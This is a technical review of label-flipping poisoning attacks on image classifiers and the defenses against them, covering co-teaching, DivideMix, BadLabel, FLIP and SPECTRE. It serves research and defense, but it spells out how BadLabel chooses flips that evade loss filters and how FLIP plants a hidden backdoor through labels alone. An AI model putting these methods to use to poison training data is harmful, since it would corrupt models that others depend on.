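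Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker added a fixed pattern only to images that GAS would rate as uninfluential. The attacker knew the network's random starting parameters, yet the AUPRC for finding the poison fell by only 7%, to 0.93. In the other, the attacker altered images both to fool the classifier and to lower an estimate of GAS. The AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the true target's average rank among the suspects worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. For one pair of classes, however, the defense deleted just 17.5% of the poison before the target's prediction changed. The rest stayed in the training set, where it could contribute to a later attack.

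None of these attacks used label flips alone. The first adaptive attack is closest to what a label flipper can do, since both choose from existing examples. Its small effect is encouraging. A group of flipped lottery emails should also stand out when the defender examines another lottery email, because their gradients would be similar. But an attacker can flip too few labels to produce the number of high scores the defender looks for, or flip so many that they no longer look unusual (Hammoudeh and Lowd give 10% of the data as an example).

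### Attackers who manipulate the scores

Two further studies attacked influence scores directly, and neither limited the attacker to changing labels. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024), the attacker trains the model, while the data and labels stay fixed. The attacker looks for parameters close to those of the honestly trained model that give a chosen example a higher score. The motive is financial, since a data market might pay more for examples with high influence.

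With linear classifiers on image features, this attacker could move between 64% and 88% of randomly chosen examples to first place in the ranking, depending on the dataset, while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some examples cannot be manipulated this way, whatever the model. A crowd worker who flips labels cannot carry out this attack, but an outside company that trains the defender's model could, so scores from that model may be misleading even if the defender computes them honestly.

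Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, studied a data seller who alters images but keeps their labels. The seller doesn't need to know the training method. Their target is the memorization score, a form of self-influence based on actual retraining:

> memorization of (x, y) = P(model predicts y for x, trained with the example) − P(model predicts y for x, trained without it)

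The seller treats an image as a table of numbers, computes its pseudoinverse (a generalization of the reciprocal), and rescales the result into a new image. The new image looks nothing like a natural picture, so the model can learn its label only by memorizing it.

With ten altered images, the average memorization score rose by 0.62 on MNIST, from 0.01 for ordinary images, and by 0.43 on CIFAR-10, from 0.23. A seller wants high scores, whereas a label flipper usually wants low ones. But an attacker could also use high scores to fill the top of the list with decoys and waste an inspector's time.

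The increase was smaller when the seller altered more images. With 1,000 altered images, it was only 0.20 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10. The group effect would explain this, because a model that has learned from 999 strange images may already handle the last one. This hurts the seller but helps an attacker who wants a group of flipped labels to go unnoticed.

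## Co-teaching and other selection by small loss

Influence methods score a label after the network has trained on it and may already have memorized it. Selection methods instead track each example's loss during training and stop using labels that look wrong before the network has time to learn them.

### Early learning

Neural networks usually fit correct labels before random wrong ones, a pattern called early learning. In *LiNC* (2026), for example, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg fine-tuned a network on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, after giving half of the training images random wrong labels. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images peaked at 94.9%, then fell to 50.6% by the end of training as the network memorized the wrong labels.

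A small example shows why networks fit correct labels before false ones. Suppose 100 photographs of trucks all show wheels, and 20 of them have the false label "frog". At the start of training, 80 photographs push the network to connect wheels with "truck" and 20 push it toward "frog", a net push of 60 for the correct class. Each photograph also has incidental features, such as an unusual cloud, but only that photograph pushes the network to use them. The network therefore learns about wheels first and classifies all 100 photographs as trucks, which gives the 20 false labels a high loss. Later, when the correct labels fit well and push less, the network starts using the incidental features to fit the false ones.

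*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. In the proof, each input combines a pattern shared by its class with its own random noise. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including those with flipped labels. In the second stage, it memorizes some of the flipped labels. Its error on new inputs that share some of the training inputs' noise is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates.

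The small-loss rule, which treats the examples with the lowest current training loss as correctly labeled, follows from this. The 2025 proof shows that the rule works at the end of the first stage, but it assumes that flips are random and affect less than half of each class. When flips are random, the flipped examples have nothing in common that would help the network learn them together. If 60 of the 100 truck photographs had the label "frog", the net push on wheels would be 20 toward "frog", and the 40 correctly labeled photographs would have the high loss.

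### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. The data arrives in batches of 128 examples, and for each batch:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network takes a training step on the examples that the other one selected.

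The share of each batch that a network selects is the keep rate:

> R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T / T_k, 1)

T is the number of passes through the data so far, τ is the assumed share of wrong labels, and T_k is usually 10. With τ = 0.45, the networks use 77.5% of each batch at the fifth pass and 55%, or about 70 examples, from the tenth pass on. They can safely use nearly all of each batch at first because they have not started to memorize the wrong labels.

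The exchange is meant to stop mistakes from reinforcing themselves. If a network trains on its own selection, a flipped example that it selects once has an even lower loss next time and is selected again. A second network with a different starting point makes different mistakes, so it may give that example a high loss. The exchange helps only with flips that the two networks learn at different times. If the flips form a pattern that any network would learn, both networks will select them.

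The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy over the last ten passes. The version of MentorNet tested is a single network that selects its own low-loss examples.

| Wrong labels | Plain training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random class | 76.25% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| 50%, random class | 48.87% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
| 45%, always the same wrong class | 49.50% | 58.14% | 72.62% |

Han and colleagues gave the method the true noise rate, which a defender facing an attacker would not know. They suggest estimating it with a validation set. They also tested incorrect rates on MNIST, with 45% of each digit's labels changed to one other digit. Accuracy was 87.6% with the true rate and 66.7% when the networks dropped half as many examples as there were wrong labels. Dropping a quarter more than the true rate raised accuracy to 97.9%, but dropping half more reduced it to 69.5%.

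When given the true flip rate, co-teaching drops as many examples as there are flips, so for each flip it keeps, it drops one correctly labeled example. The correctly labeled examples it drops are those with the highest loss, mostly hard examples that some later selectors are designed to keep. Dropping more than the true rate catches more flips but also discards more hard examples. That did little damage on MNIST, where most digits are easy. With 20% random flips, dropping 30% of the data gave the best accuracy, 99.4%.

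Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, showed that low-loss examples still include many wrong labels when the noise rate is high. They argue that the loss on a memorized label rises when the network changes slightly, while the loss on a label learned from a general pattern stays low. Their most successful method keeps only examples whose loss is low in the current pass and was low in each of the previous few. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels moved to the next class in the list, it reached 47.8% accuracy, against 41.0% for co-teaching. The method should work less well for a group of similar images with the same false label, because the network can learn that label as a general pattern too.

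### DivideMix

Co-teaching throws away an image together with its suspect label. DivideMix, which Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, ignores the label but still learns from the image. It also trains two networks:

1. Train both networks on all the labels for a short warm-up, ten passes for CIFAR-10.
2. Compute every example's loss and fit a Gaussian mixture to the losses. This is a sum of two bell curves, one for low losses and one for high losses.
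3. For each example, compute w, the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve. Keep the label if w is at least 0.5, and otherwise treat the image as unlabeled.
4. Give each network the division that the other one produced.
5. Let the networks guess labels for the unlabeled images, then train on both parts with MixMatch, a method for learning from partly labeled data. MixMatch blends pairs of images and their labels.
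6. Repeat from step 2 at every pass.

DivideMix also adjusts the labels it keeps. It replaces a given label y with a mixture of y and the network's own prediction p:

> new label = w × y + (1 − w) × p

Suppose an image has the label "cat" with w = 0.6, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 and "dog" 0.8. The new label is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 cat and 0.32 dog. DivideMix then squares these numbers and rescales them to sum to one, which gives about 0.82 cat and 0.18 dog.

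The mixture determines the number of suspects, so the defender does not need to know the noise rate. However, Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose how much weight to give the unlabeled images. A hard example with a suspect label stays in training, but with the label the networks predict. If that prediction is wrong, the effect is the same as relabeling the example incorrectly.

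The results were much better than earlier ones. The table gives the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached at any point in training. Li and colleagues drew the random labels from all ten classes, so about a tenth of them were correct by chance.

| Labels replaced | Plain training | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 86.8% | 96.1% |
| 50%, random | 79.4% | 94.6% |
| 80%, random | 62.9% | 93.2% |
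| 40%, similar class | 85.0% | 93.4% |

Using two networks contributed little to DivideMix's accuracy. In the test with similar classes, a single DivideMix network scored 92.7% when it trained with a partner and 91.9% when it used its own division of the data. Removing the step that adjusts kept labels lowered accuracy much more, from 93.4% to 87.7%.

The test with similar classes also gave early evidence that the small-loss rule can fail. When the false labels were consistent, such as deer labeled as horses, the network fitted them during the warm-up. Most losses were then close to zero, so the mixture could not separate them. Li and colleagues therefore penalized confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out again.

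### BadLabel

In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) designed a two-part attack to make the losses of false and correct labels indistinguishable. The attacker needs the correctly labeled dataset but does not need to know which defense the victim will use.

First, the attacker trains an ordinary network on the correct labels and keeps an affinity score for every combination of image and class. The score starts at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After each of 120 passes, the attacker updates it:

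> new affinity = old affinity − α × (gradient of the loss with respect to the label)

With the usual cross-entropy loss, this adds α × log p to the affinity of each class, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The attacker then rescales the scores. An image's affinity to a class is therefore low if the network has given that class a low probability throughout training.

Suppose the network gives a truck photograph a probability of 0.98 for "truck", 0.0199 for "car" and 0.0001 for "frog". With α = 0.1, as in the experiments, ten passes with these predictions would change the affinities to about 0.98, −3.9 and −9.2 if we ignore the rescaling.

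In the second part, the attacker sorts the images by their lowest affinity to any class. Starting with the lowest, the attacker gives each image its lowest-affinity label, such as "frog" for the truck, until the flip budget runs out.

These labels can evade a loss filter because the victim's network trains on them from the start, although a network trained on correct labels would give them the highest losses of any labels. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, false labels tended to have lower losses than correct ones after only five passes through the training data.

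They attribute the damage to clusters of false labels far from the class boundaries. A network probably learns these clusters first because the attack picks images that the clean network classifies with high confidence, which are mostly typical of their class and easy to learn. Similar images are also likely to have the same least plausible class, so they get the same false label. The victim's network is then trained on many typical trucks labeled "frog", while the trucks that still have correct labels are less typical and harder to fit.

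The accuracy of plain training supports this explanation. With 40% random flips, accuracy peaked at 79.90% and ended at 64.79%, a drop that usually indicates early learning. With 40% BadLabel flips, it peaked at only 58.79% and ended at 55.72%, so the network never went through an early stage of ignoring most of the false labels. At all four BadLabel flip rates, peak accuracy was close to the share of labels that were still correct, which is about what a network would score if it had learned the false labels as a general rule and applied them to similar test images.

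### How selection fails

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods for learning with wrong labels against the same BadLabel flips. The table gives the best accuracy reached on CIFAR-10 at any point in training.

| Flips | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% random | 79.90% | 84.80% | 95.08% |
| 20% BadLabel | 76.76% | 80.41% | 84.81% |
| 40% BadLabel | 58.79% | 56.81% | 58.44% |
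| 60% BadLabel | 39.64% | 14.42% | 28.38% |
| 80% BadLabel | 17.80% | 10.51% | 6.87% |

At 20%, both selectors still helped. At 40% they were slightly worse than plain training, and at 60% they were much worse. Simple arithmetic shows how selection can add to the damage. Suppose co-teaching knows the flip rate, and every false label has a lower loss than every correct one:

| Flip rate | False labels | Examples kept | False share of the kept examples |
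|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 25% |
| 40% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 67% |
| 60% | 30,000 | 20,000 | 100% |

At a 20% flip rate, even a completely reversed ranking does limited harm because co-teaching drops only a fifth of the data, but at 60% it would leave no correct labels. The real ranking was not completely reversed, at least at 40%, but the calculation matches the collapse in accuracy as the flip rate rises.

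Sample selection seems to be the weak point. The three methods that Zhang and colleagues class as sample selection (co-teaching, DivideMix and ProMix) had the three lowest accuracies at 60% BadLabel, with ProMix at 24.87%. Most of the others scored between 34% and 38%, a little below plain training. Only SOP, which adds extra parameters to absorb label errors, was clearly better than plain training, at 42.59%.

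Part of co-teaching's poor result at 60% may come from the setup. In these experiments, it also did worse than plain training with 60% random flips (58.25% against 69.79%), although Lee and Chung had found it about ten points better at that rate. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with DenseNet, a different type of network, co-teaching reached 80.94% with 60% random flips and 10.04% with BadLabel. This also shows that the attack transfers between network types, since the attacker had not used DenseNet to compute the flips.

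The pattern was less consistent in other tests. On CIFAR-100 at 60% BadLabel, DivideMix was slightly better than plain training, 19.17% against 17.70%, while co-teaching fell to 3.97%. At 20%, co-teaching was sometimes worse than plain training, by about one point with DenseNet and by more than two points on CIFAR-100.

Accidental errors may cause similar failures if they are plausible enough. Islam and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded images, had a group of classifiers label them, and attached those labels to the original images. They report that co-teaching and DivideMix can fail on such labels at noise rates that both methods tolerate when the errors come from weak classifiers. At around 20% noise, however, co-teaching still did better than plain training (84.3% against 78.9% for images obscured by artificial snow). The DivideMix results are hard to interpret because it scored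 15 points below plain training even in the comparison dataset with only 11% wrong labels. This is far from the results of Li and colleagues and suggests a problem with how Islam and colleagues set up DivideMix.

### Newer methods with the same assumption

Later methods have replaced the hard cutoff with gradual weights, but many still treat a low loss as a sign of a correct label. ANTIDOTE, by Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, lets training choose both the model and the weights of the examples, within a limit on how uneven the weights can be. In one version, the weight of an example is proportional to

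> exp(−loss / λ)

where training adjusts λ. With λ = 1, an example with a loss of 0.1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 1.1. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels in the affected classes changed to a similar class, ANTIDOTE reached 84.60%, against 79.43% for the best competing loss function.

Birrell and Ebrahimi mention attackers as a motive for their method, ANTIDOTE, and prove that its ideal version recovers the true labels. But the proof assumes that every input has the same chance of keeping its correct label, and that no wrong label is as likely as the correct one. BadLabel breaks the first condition by choosing which images to mislabel. If the network fits the false labels first, ANTIDOTE will give them more weight than the correct ones.

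LiNC instead learns a trust value for each label. Trust rises when the label's surprisal under the network is lower than the network's average uncertainty, and falls otherwise. Moturu and colleagues then fit a mixture of three bell curves to the trust values and relabel only the least trusted group, so that ambiguous examples keep their labels. With 20% random flips on a set of medical scans, trust separated false from correct labels with an AUROC of 0.98. The tests used only random flips. A false label that the network learns early would gain trust, and LiNC might then relabel correct examples that conflict with it.

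### Robust DivideMix

Zhang and colleagues also built a defense against their own attack. Robust DivideMix starts with a short warm-up, only four passes for BadLabel on CIFAR-10. It then changes the labels in the direction that increases the loss:

> perturbed label = given label + λ × (gradient of the loss with respect to the label)

Here λ sets the size of the change. False labels have lower losses than true ones before this step and higher losses after it, so the usual small-loss rule works again. Zhang and colleagues describe the false labels as more sensitive to the change.

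The formula suggests a simpler account. With cross-entropy loss, each class gains λ × (−log p), so the least likely class gains the most. They compute the new losses with a single class as the label. If that is the class with the highest perturbed score, an example switches to its least likely class whenever

> p(given label) / p(least likely class) > exp(1/λ)

With λ = 0.8, this happens when the network assigns the given label more than about 3.5 times the probability of the least likely label. Labels that the network already fits well therefore switch and get a high loss, while those it has not fitted mostly do not switch. In effect, the first division treats the labels learned earliest as suspect.

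The method next fits a Bayesian Gaussian mixture, which can infer the number of curves from the data. It trains for one pass on the resulting division and then stops perturbing labels. At each later pass it computes a new division, but uses it only if the mixture converges quickly. Slow convergence suggests that the losses form a single cluster, so the method keeps its previous division.

Refusing bad divisions mattered at least as much as perturbing the labels. At 40% BadLabel noise, removing the refusals lowered accuracy from 86.70% to 53.47%, while removing the perturbation lowered it to 60.16%.

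The full results on CIFAR-10 show large gains against BadLabel and some losses elsewhere. "Input-dependent" flips are more likely for some images than for others of the same class.

| Flips | DivideMix | Robust DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% BadLabel | 84.81% | 92.07% |
| 40% BadLabel | 58.44% | 86.70% |
| 60% BadLabel | 28.38% | 76.47% |
| 80% BadLabel | 6.87% | 27.41% |
| 40% random | 95.08% | 94.84% |
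| 80% random | 81.95% | 61.59% |
| 40% similar class | 94.20% | 86.88% |
| 40% input-dependent | 85.84% | 89.71% |
| 60% input-dependent | 81.59% | 78.12% |

On CIFAR-100 at 40% BadLabel, accuracy improved by only about four points, from 42.72% to 46.64%. Zhang and colleagues say that their method, Robust DivideMix, had the highest accuracy at every BadLabel rate, but their tables show higher accuracy for other methods in some cases. ProMix reached 94.95% on CIFAR-10 at 20%, and RoG reached 58.61% on CIFAR-100 at 40%, 12 points more than Robust DivideMix.

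A bigger problem is that they chose λ to suit the type and amount of noise. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.2 for ordinary noise and between 0.5 and 1.0 for BadLabel. With λ = 0.2, accuracy was 70.33% at 40% BadLabel and 45.25% at 60%, even though the other settings still suited the attack. Using λ = 1.0 on random flips lowered average accuracy from 86.53% to 70.10%, as one would expect if a strong perturbation makes the labels learned first look suspect. A defender who does not know whether an attack took place has no obvious way to choose λ, except by checking the final models on a trusted set.

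### Small budgets and tailored attacks

The lowest BadLabel budget was 20%, or 10,000 labels on CIFAR-10. Paudice and colleagues also allowed 20%, but their training set had 100 examples. Koh and colleagues limited their attacker to 3%, and the attack on truck recordings needed 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues warn that a small number of such flips could seriously threaten real systems, but they did not test one.

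These results give little reason to expect a small BadLabel attack to reduce overall accuracy much. With 3% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, co-teaching would keep 48,500 examples. Even if it missed all 1,500 flips, the share of false labels would rise only from 3% to 3.1%. But the flips could still make the model learn false labels before true ones within one small group. If 200 of 300 very similar images had the same false label, the 100 correctly labeled images could have the highest losses in the dataset, and co-teaching might drop them all. Loss filters could have the same weakness against backdoors, in which changed labels teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger.

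BadLabel is also not a fully adaptive attack. It exploits the general assumption behind loss-based selection, but the attacker uses a standard network and never runs the victim's defense. An attacker who simulated co-teaching or DivideMix could choose flipped labels that the method keeps, and might need fewer of them. The success of Robust DivideMix is even weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues designed and tuned it against a fixed attack.

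As of December 2026, no published attack appears to be tailored to Robust DivideMix or to a later selector. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies how much damage label flips can do to training in general.

An attacker could try combining BadLabel flips with random ones. A strong perturbation should expose the BadLabel flips, which the network learns early. But the network would not yet have fitted the random flips, so many of them would keep a moderate loss and could pass as correct. A weak perturbation should expose the random flips but could miss the BadLabel ones.

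## Auditing labels against a label-only backdoor

BadLabel lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a defender can see that something is wrong. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model fails only on images that carry a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and relabeling them. FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues, changes only the labels, so the victim's training images never contain the trigger. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 still makes a network classify almost every truck with the trigger as a deer.

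FLIP is a targeted attack, while most tests of label cleaning use attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Dey and Islam used FLIP to compare several label cleaners. For each cleaner, they deleted the images it flagged, trained a new network on the rest, and measured how often the trigger still worked.

### How FLIP chooses labels

The attacker needs a copy of the training images and a guess at the victim's type of network. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, FLIP has three steps:

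1. Copy every truck image, add the wave pattern to the copies, label them "deer", and train "expert" networks on the enlarged dataset. The experts learn an ordinary backdoor. Save their parameters during the first 20 passes.
2. Search for labels that would teach the same backdoor without the trigger. Start from saved parameters θ and take one training step on a batch that includes images with the trigger, which gives θ_expert. Then go back to θ and take one step on the same batch with the trigger removed and the candidate labels attached, which gives θ_labels. Adjust the labels to reduce

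> ‖θ_expert − θ_labels‖² / ‖θ_expert − θ‖²

3. The search gives every image a score for each class. Rank the images by their highest score for a wrong class minus their score for the correct class. Flip the labels of the top-ranked images to that wrong class.

If the distance in step 2 were zero throughout training, the victim would end up with the expert's parameters, and therefore its backdoor. The match is imperfect in practice, but a few hundred flips are enough to implant the backdoor. The table gives the results for a ResNet-32, a small image network. The last column shows the results when the attacker instead gives the target label to random images of one class.

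| Labels flipped | Accuracy under FLIP | Attack success, FLIP | Attack success, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 150 | 92.3% | 12.4% | – |
| 300 | 92.1% | 54.9% | – |
| 500 | 91.7% | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% | 99.8% | 23.0% |

Choosing images at random reached 94.9% only with 5,000 flips, which is every image in the class. A model trained on those labels misclassifies the whole class with or without the trigger, so the attacker gains nothing from the trigger. Choosing the images that look most like the trigger was only slightly better than choosing at random.

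FLIP is easier to notice than its effect on overall accuracy suggests. Dey and Islam counted 1,297 truck images among the 1,500 flips, about a quarter of all the truck images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran an attack of this kind in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* and found that accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average but 13.3 points in the source class. A defender with a trusted set could detect the larger drop by checking each class separately.

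The two groups' results differ on how much the attacker must know about the victim's network. Jha and colleagues designed flips for a ResNet-32 and had 98% success against a ResNet-18, 63% against a VGG-19 and 40% against a large pretrained network with a newly trained last layer. Xu and colleagues had 86.3% success when the victim's network resembled the attacker's, but only 3.4% against a vision transformer. They tried to make the backdoor work on images from every class except the target rather than from just one class, which is harder and may explain part of the gap. Dey and Islam tested their defenses against FLIP with the attacker and victim using the same network, which favors the attacker.

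### The same score in different feature spaces

Dey and Islam gave each image a neighbor score, the share of its 20 nearest neighbors that have a different label. They computed the score in several feature spaces, using the same images and the same 1,500 flips each time. One space came from a ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels. Two came from DINOv2, a public image network trained on web images without labels, which they used without further training. As a control, they also trained a ResNet-32 on the correct labels.

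| Source of the features | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, truck to deer | AUPRC, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, flipped labels | 0.546 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2, 22 million parameters | 0.967 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2, 87 million parameters | – | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

On the dog-to-cat attack, the score was barely better than guessing in the features of the network that had learned the flips.

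The audit fails because training on the false labels changes the features it relies on. The last layer of a classifier can separate two classes only if the earlier layers place them in different regions, so to fit a dog photograph with the label "cat", the network has to move that photograph's features toward the cats. When the defender later looks up its nearest neighbors, most of them are cats, and the false label looks normal. Jha and colleagues plotted the flipped images merging into the target class as training went on. DINOv2 computes features from the pixels alone, so changing a label cannot move an image's features. If 18 of the photograph's 20 neighbors have the label "dog", its score is 0.9, regardless of its own label.

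The control shows that the ResNet-32 design did not cause the failure, since the same network produced excellent features when trained on correct labels. But Dey and Islam overstate the result when they call supervised features an excellent space for this task. The control network had trained on the correct label of every image under examination, so its features already reflected those labels. A network trained on correct labels for other images might do much worse. They also did not test a ResNet-32 trained on the rest of the suspect data, as in cross-validation.

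Pretrained features can make a detector worse. Activation clustering splits the images of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one, without comparing labels. Among images labeled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 in the poisoned network's features and 0.122 in DINOv2's. Dey and Islam explain that the poisoned network has learned the trigger and so creates the separate group that this method relies on. They add that the split in DINOv2's features is unrelated to the poison, but an AUROC of 0.122 is far from chance, since reversing the ranking would give 0.878. The two groups were almost equal in size, and most of the flipped dogs seem to have fallen into the slightly larger one, which the method treats as clean.

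### The prototype score

The detector that did best in the retraining tests compares each image with the average of every class. Let fᵢ be the feature vector of image i and μ_c the average feature vector of the images labeled c, both rescaled to length one. The prototype score is

> p(i) = max over c of (fᵢ · μ_c) − fᵢ · μ_given

where μ_given is the average for the image's given label. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.70 to the dog average and 0.55 to the cat average, its score is 0.15 under the label "cat" and zero under the label "dog". More than nine in ten training images score exactly zero.

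Flipped labels shift the class averages, which are computed from the suspect labels. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,499 of the roughly 6,500 images labeled "cat" (23%) had flipped labels. Dey and Islam therefore compute a first average for each class, drop the 20% of the class farthest from it, and average the rest. They did not try other percentages.

With the smaller DINOv2 network, the trimmed prototype score had an AUPRC of 0.98 on truck to deer and 0.73 on dog to cat, compared with 0.61 and 0.35 for the neighbor score. These gains are slightly larger than those the neighbor score got from moving to DINOv2, which weakens the paper's claim that the feature space matters more than the score. However, no score worked well in the poisoned features, where the trimmed prototype score had an AUPRC of 0.27 and 0.04, respectively.

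The difference arises partly because the neighbor score can take only 21 values. On truck to deer, 396 images tied at the maximum, and the order among them was arbitrary. A class average also depends on thousands of labels, so a few flips close together hardly change it.

### SPECTRE

Jha and colleagues tested three defenses against FLIP and recommended SPECTRE. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, designed it for ordinary backdoors, with altered images. It looks for unusual examples inside a model trained on the poisoned data:

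1. Train a network on all the data and take the features of the images in the class under attack.
2. Reduce the features to a smaller number of dimensions.
3. Estimate the average and the spread of the clean images with robust statistics, which a small share of poisoned examples cannot shift far.
4. Rescale the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Poisoned images may differ from clean ones in a direction where clean images vary little, and this step makes that difference stand out.
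5. Score every image, delete 1.5 times as many images as there are poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

The score is h'Qh / trace(Q), where h is the rescaled feature vector and h' its transpose. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions in which the rescaled data still varies a lot:

> Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

S is the covariance matrix of the rescaled data, and ‖S‖ is its largest eigenvalue. Without poison, S would be close to the identity matrix I. With α = 0, the score is the average squared feature. With a very large α, it depends only on the direction of greatest variation. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 because each extreme failed against some attacks.

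An earlier method, spectral signatures, uses only the direction of greatest variation and skips the rescaling. When Hayase and colleagues added 250 images, each with one altered pixel, to CIFAR-10, spectral signatures left attack success at 88%, compared with 89% without a defense. SPECTRE reduced it to 0.1%. With 1,500 FLIP labels, Jha and colleagues measured attack success of 86.3% after activation clustering, 79.4% after spectral signatures and 1.7% after SPECTRE. Jonathan Hayase and Sewoong Oh worked on both FLIP and SPECTRE, so a replication by another group was useful.

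### Results after retraining

Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE stops the truck-to-deer attack. The table gives their averages over three training runs. A network trained on correct labels had an accuracy of 92.57%.

| Attack and defense | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defense | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
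| Truck to deer, trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat, no defense | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat, trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

The prototype audit deleted less than a third as many images and produced a better model under both attacks. In the dog-to-cat attack, that model classified 24.30% of dogs with the trigger as cats. Not all of these errors are due to the backdoor, since a network trained on correct labels also classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

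The figure of 10,000 deletions overstates what SPECTRE needs. Dey and Islam had it delete 20% of every class, but the original method first finds the class under attack and deletes only from that class. For 1,500 flips, it would delete 2,250 images. Dey and Islam say no defender knows the target class, but Hayase and colleagues included a step to find it, which runs the method on each class and picks the one with the highest average score. It identified the correct class for every attack they tried with a success rate above 33%, though all of those attacks altered images. The original method also needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, which is hard to provide for a defender who does not know whether an attack took place.

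On the dog-to-cat flips, SPECTRE improved a lot when Dey and Islam gave it the target class. It then caught 82.8% of the flips and deleted 1,739 correctly labeled images, while the prototype audit caught 90% and deleted 2,082. They did not train a new model on the data left after SPECTRE's smaller set of deletions, so the effect on the backdoor is unknown.

### Correct images deleted

Dey and Islam compared the methods by counting how many correctly labeled images each one deletes to catch 90% of the flips. SPECTRE and the two related methods again deleted the same share of every class. The loss filter deletes images on which the poisoned network has a high loss.

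| Method | Correct images deleted, truck to deer | Correct images deleted, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototype | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never caught 90% |
| Loss filter | 14,382 | 29,393 |

A real defender could not achieve 69, because stopping at exactly 90% requires knowing which labels the attacker flipped. In the retraining test, the prototype audit deleted 2,981 images on truck to deer. Only 1,500 labels had been flipped, so at least 1,481 of the deleted images had correct labels. On dog to cat, at least 1,228 did. Losing these images did little harm to average accuracy, as the retrained models were still within 0.7 points of a model trained on correct labels.

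The prototype score also has no good stopping rule of its own. Dey and Islam counted the images whose label differed from most of their neighbors' labels, then deleted that many from the top of the prototype ranking. A defender can do this without trusted labels but must compute both scores. Applying the same cutoff of 0.5 directly to the untrimmed prototype score would have flagged only 61 images on truck to deer and three on dog to cat. A rule that looks for a natural break in the scores did better, flagging 1,405 and 1,630 images, respectively, and catching 88.3% and 70.8% of the flips, but Dey and Islam did not retrain a model with it.

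Computing time is a smaller concern. Running the smaller DINOv2 network over all 50,000 images took 278 seconds, and training the ResNet-32 took 3,372 seconds. Including the final training run, the prototype audit took 1.08 times as long as training once. SPECTRE took twice as long because the defender has to train a poisoned network first.

### When a better ranking gives a worse model

Dey and Islam also made every detector delete the same number of images, 2,981 on truck to deer and 2,728 on dog to cat. Every detector used DINOv2 features. One of the detectors was confident learning, which compares labels with a model's held-out probabilities.

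| Detector | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, dog to cat | Attack success, dog to cat | AUPRC, truck to deer | Attack success, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor score | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 0.614 | 8.6% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% | 0.968 | 0.4% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.976 | 0.2% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 0.584 | 51.3% |

In the dog-to-cat case, confident learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype, but attack success was 67.3% after confident learning and 25.7% after the trimmed prototype. AUPRC, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was higher for the trimmed prototype, consistent with its lower attack success.

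AUPRC did not reliably predict attack success either. On truck to deer, the neighbor score and confident learning had similar AUPRC (0.614 and 0.584), but attack success after deletion was 8.6% with the neighbor score and 51.3% with confident learning. This may be because FLIP's success rises from 12% at 150 flips to 87% at 500, so missing a few more flips in that range makes a large difference. The neighbor score missed about 130 of the 1,500 flips. Confident learning left about as much attack success as 300 well-chosen flips produce, so it probably missed at least that many. The number of flips left after deletion may therefore predict attack success better than either summary of the ranking, although some flips do more harm than others.

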